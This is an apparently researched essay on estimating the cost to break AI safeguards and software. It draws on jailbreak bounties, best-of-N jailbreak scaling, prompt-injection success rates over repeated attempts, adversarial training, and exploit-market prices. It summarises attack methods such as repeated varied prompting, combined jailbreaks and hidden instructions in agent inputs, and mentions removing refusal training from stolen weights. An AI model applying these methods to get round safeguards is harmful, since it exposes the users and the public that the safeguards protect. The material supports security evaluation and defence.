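Hours spent attacking a safeguard mean little unless the attacker's skill is also known. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the counts behind the roughly tenfold advantage that FAR.AI reported for expert guidance. FAR.AI's software assembled 1,000 attacks at random from publicly documented techniques, and experts guided the choice of another 500. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (6 percent) and 385 of the guided ones (77 percent) were universal jailbreaks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2 percent and 46 percent. A guided attack was therefore about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini.

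Neither method found anything against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so expert guidance made no difference there. The experts were combining known techniques, which Jonsson and Olovsson would call the standard phase of an attack. Breaking these two stronger models may require new techniques, and FAR.AI's test did not measure how well its experts could invent them.

Test conditions can make an attack look easier or harder than it would be for a real attacker. Anthropic's testers had advantages that a criminal lacks, such as a description of the system and feedback on which answers had passed. A real attacker who isn't a scientist might not know whether an answer was any good. Anthropic's testers could also fail as often as they liked, while companies sometimes ban customers who keep making harmful requests. But a tester paid for half-detailed answers has little reason to go on to complete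 ones, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledged.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, includes skill and access in its score. In version 3.1 of the evaluation handbook, evaluators rate the "attack potential" an attack requires by adding up points under five headings. The table applies this scheme to AISI's seven-hour jailbreak.

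| Heading | Points in the scheme | Seven-hour jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and use the flaw | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, rising to 19 for more than six months | 0 |
| Skill | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical | 0 or 3 |
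| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 if access is easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialised, 7 if custom-built, 9 for several custom-built kinds | 0 or 4 |

The time and skill scores are fairly clear. Opportunity gets 0 because anyone can open a chatbot account. Knowledge and equipment need judgement. AISI works closely with the companies, and if its expert relied on details they share only under restriction, knowledge gets 3. An evaluator might count special attack software as specialised equipment and give equipment 4. The total is therefore between 6 and 13.

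Under the scheme, an attack with 9 points or fewer requires "Basic" attack potential, and one with 10 to 13 requires "Enhanced-Basic". The levels above are "Moderate", "High" and "Beyond High", which starts at 25. If an attack in the lowest band defeats a product, the product gets no resistance rating. So the better defended of AISI's two models would be at or near the bottom of the scale.

The ten-minute jailbreak would get 0 for time as well. Somebody with modest skill could use a public weakness, so it might get 3 points in total. The fortyfold difference in expert time doesn't affect the time score, because the scheme's shortest period is a day, so the two scores differ only because of skill. Even Anthropic's 30 hours, spread over a few working days, would add only one point. Evaluators would need finer steps to compare today's AI safeguards.

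The scheme at least requires evaluators to state things that an hour count omits. It also produces a single number, which Olovsson and colleagues could not do, by fixing how much time, skill and equipment count relative to one another. For example, needing an expert instead of a layman counts nearly as much as needing up to two months instead of a day. These weights are a convention, and an expert with a good tool might well cut two months of work to an afternoon.

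In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, graded the attackers who might steal a model's weights, rather than their attacks. The lowest category covers amateurs, and the other four are roughly as follows.

| Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional acting on an opportunity | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
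| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state hacking agency, routine operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Top state hacking agency, highest priority | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

By these categories, Anthropic's first bounty took about as many hours as a crime syndicate's effort. The testers spent 4,720 hours, and ten people working full time for three months would spend about 4,800. But 183 people shared the testers' hours, at about 26 each, and they were competing for separate payouts. Ten professionals who spent months on one target could build on each other's discoveries, and they would have a budget about ten times what Anthropic paid out. A hundred people working for a year would put in around 190,000 hours, about 40 times the bounty's total.

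An attacker with that much money may not bother with jailbreaks. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusal training as cheaply as from an open-weight model, and can run the model without the company's filters. For such an attacker, the cost of breaking the safeguards may be the cost of the theft, which jailbreak testing doesn't measure.

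## How does the chance of a break grow with automated attempts?

Hours are a poor measure of a scripted attack, so researchers count queries or computing instead. A query is one message to the model, which returns one answer. Computing is the processing an attack uses, which researchers measure in arithmetic operations, hours of graphics chip time, or money.

Queries are easier to measure than computing because the company that runs the model logs them. However, the price of a query can vary enormously. A red team might use a cheap AI model to write 50,000 attack messages or, for the same money, use a model that costs ten times as much per message to write 5,000 better ones. Counting queries makes the first option look like ten times the effort. Measuring computing puts both on one scale, but a defender can't observe the computing that an attacker does on her own machines. AI agents now develop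 automated attacks, and a query count leaves out the computing they use to devise each query, so the number of queries needed can fall while the attacker's bill stays the same.

### If every attempt were alike

Suppose each query has the same chance, p, of getting a harmful answer, and earlier queries make no difference to later ones. One query fails with probability 1 − p, and k queries all fail with that probability multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

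1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model breaks on 0.1 percent of queries, the chance of at least one break is 1 percent after ten queries, 9.5 percent after 100, 63 percent after 1,000 and 99.3 percent after 5,000. This is the constant breach rate that Littlewood and colleagues considered, with queries in place of effort. Such a low failure rate protects well against someone who asks once, but hardly at all against a script that sends thousands of queries.

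Real attempts depart from the formula, mostly because some requests are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests succeed on 1 percent of attempts and the rest never succeed. The average is still 0.1 percent per attempt. But after 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker has broken nearly all of the vulnerable tenth, so her success rate is about 10 percent, compared with 63 percent under the formula. Any spread in difficulty lowers the curve in this way, because further successes on a request that is already broken add nothing.

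Attempts can also duplicate one another. If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, sending a query a hundred times is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. This ratio was at least 0.97 in its main experiments, so almost every attempt produced a new response. The study also calculates success from stored attempts without assuming a value for p. If 1,000 stored attempts on one request include two successes, a random 100 of them contain at least one success 19 percent of the time, and the first success takes 334 attempts on average. This calculation works for any set of attempts, but it describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts differed.

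Learning has the opposite effect. If an attacker learns from her failures, as Littlewood and colleagues expected, p rises as she makes more attempts and the formula underestimates her chance of a break.

### Ten thousand tries at the same request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how the success rate grows with the number of attempts. They sent each of 159 harmful requests repeatedly, with random variations, until the model gave a harmful answer or they reached 10,000 attempts (7,200 for requests in images or speech). An AI grader flagged harmful answers and people checked them, counting even an incomplete answer if it was relevant to the request.

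Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, gave harmful answers to 0.6 percent of the requests when the researchers asked each one once without variation. It gave harmful answers to 41 percent within 100 varied attempts per request, and to 78 percent within 10,000. Each of the other text models gave harmful answers to at least half the requests. On GPT-4o, up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and produced harmful answers to about half.

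They fitted these results with a power law,

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

where ASR is the attack success rate, N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants for each model. The left side reaches zero when every request has been broken. Under a power law, ten times as many attempts always divide it by the same factor. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it fell from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000, which is a factor of about 1.9 for each tenfold increase. If that continued, 100,000 attempts would break 88 percent of the requests. Had all the requests been equally hard, the simple formula would have taken the attacker from 41 percent after 100 attempts to over 99 percent after 1,000.

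The chance of a break grows more slowly than that because the requests left over are the hard ones. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one needed and found similar rankings for most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

The power law, fitted to the first 1,000 attempts, predicted the success rate at the end of the run with an average error of 4.6 percentage points across text, images and speech. However, it consistently predicted too low a rate for the models that were easiest to break, so a defender who relied on the forecasts would have overestimated the security of her weakest models.

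A later paper, *Escaping Alignment* (2026), disputes that success follows an exact power law. It also disputes a report from the same year that growth becomes exponential at large N, arguing that the small number of requests in the datasets could make growth look exponential. Averaging over many different success rates can produce something close to a power law, so the curve's shape alone is weak evidence of how the attack works. A prediction for ten times as many attempts is useful whichever curve is right, but the choice of curve could matter a great deal for predictions several tenfold increases ahead.

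Each curve also describes only one method of attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined their method with another known jailbreak, they reached a 74 percent success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 274 attempts, while the original method had needed 6,000. The cost to break a system is the cost of the cheapest attack that works, so the curve for any single attack gives only an upper bound on that cost.

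### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then serve billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way of using the small test to estimate what will go wrong at the larger scale.

The method starts with the test queries that failed to get a harmful answer. For each one, it estimates the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model would give such an answer if asked again. This can be estimated by sampling many answers or calculated from the model's word probabilities. A query that failed on its only trial might still have a one-in-10,000 chance of working, which a simple count of successes would miss.

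Jones and colleagues then look at how the worst query's chance of success rises with the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from six to four. They assume that it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about one in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one in 60. In practice they fit the trend through the ten highest probabilities in the test.

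Finally, they can combine all the probabilities into the chance of at least one harmful answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This formula uses each query's own chance of success, p, which avoids the mistake of treating every query as average. It reduces to the formula for equal attempts when every p is the same. Jones and colleagues found that the total chance of a break could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

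A test of the method used 100,000 AI-written queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. It compared forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 queries with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. For misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86 percent. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the queries.

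Most of those tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller test with generally correct instructions, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the worst case's probability were off by about five percentage points on average.

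The forecasts were less useful to a red team choosing between many cheap queries and fewer expensive ones. They identified the better option in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that won more often. Their accuracy was 79 percent where the two options differed more than a hundredfold.

The method assumes that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, which is fair for ordinary customers but poor for attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues also checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale, far short of billions of queries. Still, when no attempt succeeds, the near misses indicate how fast the risk grows, while the count of successes only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

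### One attempt, ten or a hundred

Some developers now use a model's system card, the safety document released with it, to report attack success rates for several numbers of attempts. Many of these figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys them instead of its user.

Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, using a benchmark from Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks over repeated attempts, to attack models while they worked on code. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic replaced the older benchmark and reported success rates after 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The table compares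 some of these results with the rates predicted by the formula for equal attempts.

| Model and test | After one attempt | After more attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Shade on coding | 0.3% | 10.0% after 200 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Shade on coding | 17.7% | 70.0% after 200 | nearly 100% |
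| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |

The formula overestimates the chance of a break in every case, most of all when there are many attempts. Even Shade, which can learn, succeeds much less often than the formula predicts. Applying the formula to the single-attempt rate therefore overestimates a persistent attacker's chance of success, while using the single-attempt rate alone badly underestimates it.

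Anthropic dropped the older benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, and it chose the newer one partly because it distinguishes models after fewer attempts. The 63 percent for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0 percent for Opus 5 come from different attacks and different numbers of attempts, so their difference doesn't measure Anthropic's progress. The newer benchmark gives a fair comparison with Opus 4.8, the preceding Opus model, which attackers broke 5.5 percent of the time within 15 attempts.

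The number of attempts can also change which model looks safer. Suppose every attempt on model A succeeds in 10 percent of scenarios and fails in the rest, while each attempt on model B has a 1 percent chance of succeeding in any scenario. After one attempt, the attacker has broken A in 10 percent of scenarios and B in 1 percent. After ten attempts, the two are about level. After 100, the attacker has broken B in 63 percent of scenarios, while A is still at 10 percent.

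Anthropic's results for Opus 5 contain a mild case of this. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, with filters checking what the agent read. It succeeded on 0.09 percent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.18 percent against Opus 5, so Sonnet 5 looks twice as strong. But Shade broke Sonnet 5 in five scenarios and Opus 5 in only four. Neither ranking is reliable, because the rates come to about 7 and 14 successes in 8,000 attempts and the scenario counts differ by one.

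The ranking of defences can also reverse as attempts increase. When Shade attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it was operating a computer, Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 14.2 to 9.1 percent. After 200 attempts, however, Shade had succeeded in 85.7 percent of scenarios without the safeguards and 92.9 percent with them. These percentages fit a test of 14 scenarios, which would make the difference a single scenario, but there is no sign that the safeguards stopped an attacker who kept trying. The safeguards helped Claude Opus 4.6 more, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. When that model was operating a computer, the chance of a break within 200 attempts was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a constrained coding environment, attacks on the same model all failed, even with 200 attempts.

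TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's average success rates per attempt for hidden instructions against GPT-5.6, which were 3.77 percent for the Sol version, 3.32 percent for Terra and 2.94 percent for Luna. By that measure Luna is the most resistant. Anthropic's system card shows the reverse order, with success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0 percent for Sol, 30.4 percent for Terra and 43.9 percent for Luna. The two companies used different attacks, which alone could explain the reversal. Readers can't tell from OpenAI's averages whether the number of attempts also played a part, because an average doesn't show whether the successes are spread over many scenarios or concentrated in a few.

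Publishing the whole curve would remove the need to choose a number. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) does something like this by plotting the risk of a break against the amount of computing the attacker has used.

### When the defender spends computing too

A defender can use computing power to raise the attacker's costs, either by letting the model reason longer each time it answers or by doing more training in advance.

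In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying the attacker's resources and how long the models reasoned. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker had more resources. But when those resources stayed fixed, longer reasoning often pushed the success rate towards zero, so the attacker needed more resources to keep up.

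They also had 40 human red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest.

Longer reasoning also helped against a set of 35 known jailbreaks. It made little difference when an automated attacker could rewrite harmful requests freely, and the attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this more to the grading than to the model. The attacker would remove the obvious bad intent from a request, and the answer might then break no rule while still being useful for the original purpose. But a misuser would send requests of this kind, so the evidence that longer reasoning raises a misuser's costs is weak.

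Follow-up studies found that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the benefit in smaller open models, but found that more reasoning made models consistently easier to attack when the attacker could see the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computing adds more protection to models that are already robust, such as those trained against attacks.

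That kind of training, known as adversarial training, also takes computing power. The developer repeatedly attacks her own model and trains it on the attacks. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much computing power an attacker then needs. They mainly tested classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as spam, with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights.

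At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling her computing each time the defender doubled hers. If, for instance, the attacker had to double her computing only when the defender quadrupled hers, she could match a hundredfold increase by the defender with a tenfold increase of her own. The attacker's advantage was smaller with larger models. Howe and colleagues suggested that if this trend continued, large enough models could eventually take more computing to attack than to defend, but none of their models had reached that point.

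These growth rates don't account for how often the attacker and the defender must each do their computing. For spam classifiers, adversarial training that used 0.001 percent of the computing needed to build the model cut attack success from 50 percent to under 10 percent, against an attacker who used 0.0001 percent on each message. The defender therefore used only ten times as much computing as the attacker used on one message, and did so once, while the attacker in these experiments had to repeat the computation for every message. An attacker who found a universal jailbreak could reuse it, and the defender would lose that advantage.

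The protection also depends on what the defender trained against. In Howe and colleagues' tests, training on a strong attack protected models against a weaker one, but no model size reliably kept its protection when the researchers moved the attacking text to the start of the message. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalysed their data to find how much defence computing is needed to hold attack success to 10 percent or less. For classifiers of film reviews, the computing needed grew with roughly the 0.35 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed only about 2.2 times as much. That exponent is uncertain, and the wider of two ranges for it runs from −0.02 to 0.68. Spam classifiers trained only on a weak attack did not reach the target against the strong one at any model size.

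## What do exploit and bounty prices reveal?

Hours, queries and computing measure the effort attackers put into a search. Schechter wanted to infer that effort from the price at which somebody will sell a flaw. Someone who finds a flaw knows roughly what it cost her and usually won't sell it at a loss. People already trade flaws, so the prices could provide figures for the cost to break.

### Two bounds

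In Schechter's scheme, a company offers a reward for the first working exploit of a competitor's product, without needing the competitor's consent. If somebody sells one for $100, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the product costs at most $100 to break, and probably less.

The company offers a reward for each new flaw in its own product and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who can find a flaw for less than the reward has an incentive to find it and report it rather than sell it to a criminal who offers less. Schechter argued that once the company has repaired every flaw it knows about, it can claim that its product costs at least as much to break as the reward. If that lower bound exceeds the upper bound for the competitor's product, the company has shown that its own is more secure.

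If the competitor learned the details of the flaw, it could repair it and overturn the result, and the company would in effect be paying for its competitor's security. Schechter therefore wanted a third party, trusted by both the company and its customers, to confirm the sale and the price without passing on the details. The seller would also have to promise not to resell the exploit.

The upper bound is the more reliable of the two because it rests on a single sale, but it has weaknesses. Ozment (2004) noted in *Bug Auctions* that some people find a flaw by chance while using a product, at no cost to themselves. Such a person might accept $100 for a flaw that would take a deliberate searcher $10,000 of work to find, so the sale price would be far below the expected cost of a search. Schechter's reasoning also fails for a tester who would sell to a defender but never to a criminal.

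### A reward that rises

A company that sets its reward at $10,000 pays that much even for a flaw that took an afternoon to find. Schechter proposed instead starting with a small reward and raising it until somebody claims it. The person with the lowest costs might want to wait for a higher reward, but if she waits too long, it will cover the costs of the next cheapest finder, who can claim it first. The most recent prices paid therefore give an estimate of the cost to break.

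Ozment recognised Schechter's scheme as an auction. The reward starts low and rises until a seller accepts it, the reverse of a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts it. Ozment used auction theory to look for ways the scheme might fail.

In Ozment's example, a company sets the reward at $100 before its product goes on sale and adds a dollar an hour. (Ozment writes "$1/day", but his totals fit only an hourly rate.) Each report resets the reward to its starting value. After two weeks without a report, the reward has reached $436 and the company releases the product. The company now starts the reward at $250, which it advertises as its security assurance. Testers report four more flaws, then none for 32 days, and the reward reaches $1,018.

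A competitor points out that people have found four flaws in a company's product and none in the competitor's. The company offers $100 for a flaw in the competitor's product, and somebody soon sells it one. Customers can now see that the competitor's product had no known flaws only because nobody had been paying for them.

The scheme's cost is fairly easy to forecast. The company pays the starting reward once for each flaw, plus the hourly increase for as long as the auction runs. Ten flaws in a year would cost 10 × $250 + 8,760 × $1, or $11,260.

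However, waiting may carry little risk for a finder. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, analysed more than 200 exploits from a private group's records for 2002 to 2016. They estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stock of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, a finder who waited those 32 days for the reward to quadruple would face a risk of about half a percent that someone else disclosed her flaw. Somebody might report a different flaw and reset the reward, but she could still sell hers later.

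Professionals chose the flaws in those records. A newly released product probably contains easier flaws that several people would find, which would make waiting to report them riskier. Still, Ozment accepted that a rising reward may be useless if finders don't expect others to discover the same flaws. A reward of $1,018 could be unclaimed because the finder is waiting for it to grow.

### Why a finder may not come forward

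The lower bound also assumes that the people who could break a product cheaply know about the reward, trust the company to pay it and have no better offer.

A tester who knows about a reward may still never look for flaws, because she must first learn how the product works and earns nothing for that effort if she finds none. Ozment cited research showing that an auctioneer can gain more from one extra bidder than from perfecting the rules. He therefore proposed attracting testers with a high opening reward and public credit for finders. He also wanted the company to commit to a minimum duration or total payout, so that testers could spread the effort of learning the product over several flaws. Without such measures, a reward on an obscure product may go unclaimed simply because nobody has studied the product.

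A tester may also doubt that the company will pay. The company could claim that somebody had already reported the flaw, or play down its severity. It could also plant a flaw and have an accomplice report it, to push a high reward back to its minimum. Ozment wanted a third party to judge the reports and hold the money in advance. If a tester thinks she has only an even chance of being paid, a $20,000 reward is worth $10,000 to her. If the reward goes unclaimed, the company has evidence only that finding a flaw costs more than about $10,000.

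Private sales suffer from the same distrust. Miller (2007) described in *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* how hard it is to sell an exploit fairly. He sold a flaw in the Linux operating system to a US government agency for $50,000, after giving up an $80,000 offer that required the exploit to work on a particular version. Tsyrklevich (2015) found in leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian maker of surveillance software, that buyers usually paid only after receiving and testing an exploit, so sellers had to trust them. A buyer who wanted exclusive use also had to trust the seller. The national security publication Lawfare covered a case in which an insider broke such trust by selling eight exploits to Russia.

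Open auctions might have produced better prices. The Register (2005) described an attempt to auction a flaw in Microsoft Excel. The seller argued that auctions would create market pressure for more secure software. Two years earlier, a security researcher named Hoglund had planned an auction site, but he dropped it a few days before it was due to open because he was worried about liability.

A finder can also sell the same flaw twice. Ozment pointed out that she could claim a reward and then offer the flaw to criminals, truthfully telling them that it had been reported but not yet repaired. He suggested withholding part of the reward if attacks appeared before the repair, but this deters her only if criminals would pay less than the amount withheld. If criminals or governments pay more than the reward, she may sell only to them, and the company may never hear about the flaw.

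### What brokers pay

Exploit brokers buy software flaws that the maker doesn't know about, often to sell them to governments. They traditionally kept prices secret, but in November 2015 the broker Zerodium published a price list, which Paganini (2015) described in *Zerodium price list for secret Hacking methods*. According to CybersecAsia, a broker in 2019 offered up to $2 million for an exploit that removes Apple's restrictions on the iPhone, and $1 million for one that takes over WhatsApp or iMessage.

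Ablon and Bogart collected prices from published reports and from people in the trade. Most date from about 2015 to 2016.

| What the buyer gets | Price |
|---|---|
| Report of a flaw, average on two bounty platforms | $295 to $650 |
| Exploit for Flash, a program for web video and animation, sold to criminals | $30,000 to $50,000 |
| Most exploits sold to governments | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| More valuable exploits sold to governments | $150,000 to $300,000 |
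| Complete iPhone exploit | Rarely as much as $1 million |

Schechter's lower bound, which treats an unclaimed bounty as evidence that a flaw costs at least that much to find, holds only if the company outbids every other buyer. In 2016, Apple announced a bounty of up to $200,000, and the FBI reportedly paid about $1 million for a technique to unlock an iPhone. Someone who could find a suitable flaw for $100,000 had good reason to sell it to a government rather than to Apple, so an unclaimed bounty would have been weak evidence that iPhones cost $200,000 to break.

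Some people told Ablon and Bogart that exploits fetch about ten times as much from governments and criminals as from bounty programmes. Part of the difference pays for extra work, because a bounty programme often needs only a description of the flaw, while a government wants an exploit that works reliably. Many finders won't sell to attackers at any price. A bounty can therefore attract reports even when brokers pay more, but the company offering it can't tell how many finders went elsewhere.

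Published exploit prices are unreliable. A broker's list shows what it offers, but few outsiders learn what it pays. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the prices on Zerodium's list, and others said that sellers commonly exaggerate to journalists and researchers to push prices up. Tsyrklevich noted that buyers may also overpay because they negotiate badly or choose a poor exploit. Prices advertised on criminal forums are even less reliable. According to EngineerIT's *Half of dark web exploit listings target zero-day vulnerabilities*, the security company Kaspersky counted 547 listings between January 2023 and September 2024. Exploits that let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer averaged $100,000, but Kaspersky couldn't easily confirm that they worked, because the market is full of scams.

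### How much of the price is cost?

Ablon and Bogart estimated the labour cost of an exploit. They assumed that a developer with a salary of $150,000 costs her employer $210,000 a year, or about $805 per working day. The teams they interviewed took about a month to find a flaw, and in the private group's records, the median time to turn a flaw into an exploit was 22 days. The two steps together take about 37 working days, which costs about $30,000.

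This estimate leaves out failed searches, which can take up much of a developer's year. Ablon and Bogart also reported that one research team delivered about four working exploits per researcher per year. Dividing $210,000 by four gives $52,500 per exploit, which includes the failed searches. If that team is typical, governments pay one to two times the labour cost for most exploits, so an ordinary price is a reasonable guide to the cost of production.

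The highest prices depend much more on demand. Someone who knew the trade told Ablon and Bogart that exploits for Tor Browser, which hides its users' identities, sold for about a hundred times what bounty programmes paid for flaws in Firefox. Tor Browser is built largely from Firefox, so breaking it can hardly take a hundred times as much work. Governments pay more for these exploits because they want to identify Tor's users.

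Prices also depend on how the buyer plans to use an exploit. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) found that US agencies tend to buy very expensive exploits because they put so much weight on accuracy, trust and stealth. China outsources more of its operations and gets longer use from exploits by continuing to attack unpatched systems. Even within one government, the National Security Agency (NSA) and a police force might value the same exploit quite differently, because the NSA runs intelligence operations for years and, as Lawfare explains, is wary of using up an exploit on a brief operation.

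Exploit prices in criminal markets fall as the exploits age. Trend Micro's *Trends and Shifts in the Underground N-Day Exploit Market* reports that an exploit's price depends largely on how long it has been available and whether the vendor has released a patch. The price can drop sharply overnight, even though the work that went into developing the exploit hasn't changed.

A seller who keeps the right to resell can also charge each buyer less than she spent on the exploit. If she spent $52,500 and sells it to five buyers for $20,000 each, she makes a profit of $47,500. Each buyer can then break the product for $20,000, although nobody could have developed the exploit for that. If one buyer wants exclusive use, he may have to pay for the sales she gives up. Comparing two exploit prices is therefore misleading unless both sales were exclusive or neither was.

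Buyers may also pay for upkeep, because a routine update to the target can stop an exploit from working. *What Is a Bug Worth?*, an unsigned analysis of the market, claims that on well-defended products, upkeep costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months. The claim is plausible, but the analysis misreports Ablon and Bogart's average exploit lifetime of 6.9 years as the median, which was about five. One exploit team told Ablon and Bogart that it preferred its flaws to last only about 18 months, so that customers would return to buy more.

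Because so many things influence price, one dealer's relative prices for different products may be more informative than the amounts, but they still need careful interpretation. Trend Micro's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* examined an archived list from Nvwa, a Chinese buyer of flaws, and found that flaws in edge devices, the equipment that connects an organisation's network to the internet, were much cheaper than exploits for users' own computers and phones. Edge devices may be easier to break, or Nvwa's customers may have wanted flaws in them less. Most such Chinese programmes have since disappeared from public view because of changes in regulation, so a missing price can reflect a change in the law rather than anything about the product.

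### What larger rewards buy

There is little evidence that higher rewards reliably bring in more reports. If they did, a company could raise its reward step by step and note the amount at which someone reported the next flaw. *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* (Lemos, 2015) covers an analysis by researchers from MIT, Harvard, Facebook and elsewhere, who concluded that paying for private reports works best for exhausting the flaws that are easy to find.

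HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes what seems to be the same research. In that model, price alone does not control the market, and bounties help most with less mature software. Paying for better search tools is a more efficient way to find the flaws that attackers already hold. Because HackerOne makes its money from bounty programmes, its statements about their limits are more persuasive than its claims about their benefits.

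A 2015 model by Moussouris and Siegel, cited by Ablon and Bogart, helps explain why bounties work less well on mature software. In the model, the chance of two parties finding the same flaw was 9 percent in software that nobody had tested for security, and 0.08 percent in more secure software. If a company bought and fixed 1,000 flaws at those rates, it would eliminate about 90 of the flaws an attacker held in the untested software, but probably only one in the more secure software. So reports on a mature product could stop while attackers still held many usable flaws.

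Research cited by Ablon and Bogart found that bounty hunters also move between products in search of the quickest payout. When reports on a product stop, its remaining flaws may be expensive to find, or another company may have started paying more for flaws that are easier to find.

Bounty hunters looking for AI jailbreaks can depart far from Schechter's assumption that people search only when it pays. Anthropic's first bounty paid only about $20 for each hour the testers were estimated to have spent, a tenth of the expert rate assumed earlier. Some testers may have enjoyed the challenge, hoped to build a reputation or overestimated their chances of winning the top reward. Whatever their reasons, they put in far more effort than the payouts would suggest.

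Anthropic later more than doubled its top reward but also changed the filters and the questions, so the results don't show how many extra flaws the higher reward uncovered. Neither bounty met Schechter's conditions, because Anthropic invited the testers, whereas his standing reward is open to anyone who can break the system.

### When AI does the searching

A bound set by a reward holds only while the cost of searching stays roughly the same. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that AI is making ordinary flaws so cheap to find that less sophisticated software makers will receive reports of more flaws than they can fix. It also predicts that AI will help defenders by making it cheaper to redesign software so that whole classes of flaw disappear.

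AISI's simulated company network gives a firmer example, though only for one network. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but two newer models did for under $500. Suppose the owner of a similar network had offered $1,000 for a break-in. Nobody would have claimed the reward while GPT-5.6 Sol was the best available searcher, but someone using either newer model without its safeguards could have made a profit. The owner's lower bound on the cost of a break-in would have failed even though the network had not changed.

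A standing reward also costs a company more when flaws become cheaper to find. Ozment warned that a company promising $20,000 per flaw could face a large bill if many distinct reports arrived at once. Fifty would cost it $1 million. If the company then lowers or withdraws the reward, it loses its lower bound on the cost of finding a flaw. Ozment thought that makers with strong competitors would rather release early than keep testing until the reports stopped. Panton (2013) argued in *Strengthening DoD Cyber Security with the Vulnerability Market* that early testing could pay for itself. He calculated from the history of flaws in Adobe Acrobat that finding a quarter of them before release could save more than a quarter of the lifetime cost of dealing with them.

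False reports add to the company's costs, and AI can write convincing ones for almost nothing. Suppose checking a report costs $100 and only 50 of 1,000 reports are genuine. The company then spends $2,000 on checks per genuine report, before paying any reward. Schechter anticipated frivolous reports. He wanted each report to include a program demonstrating the flaw, and he suggested charging testers for the cost of handling their reports. A fee would discourage mass submissions, but it might also put off an ordinary user who finds a flaw by chance.

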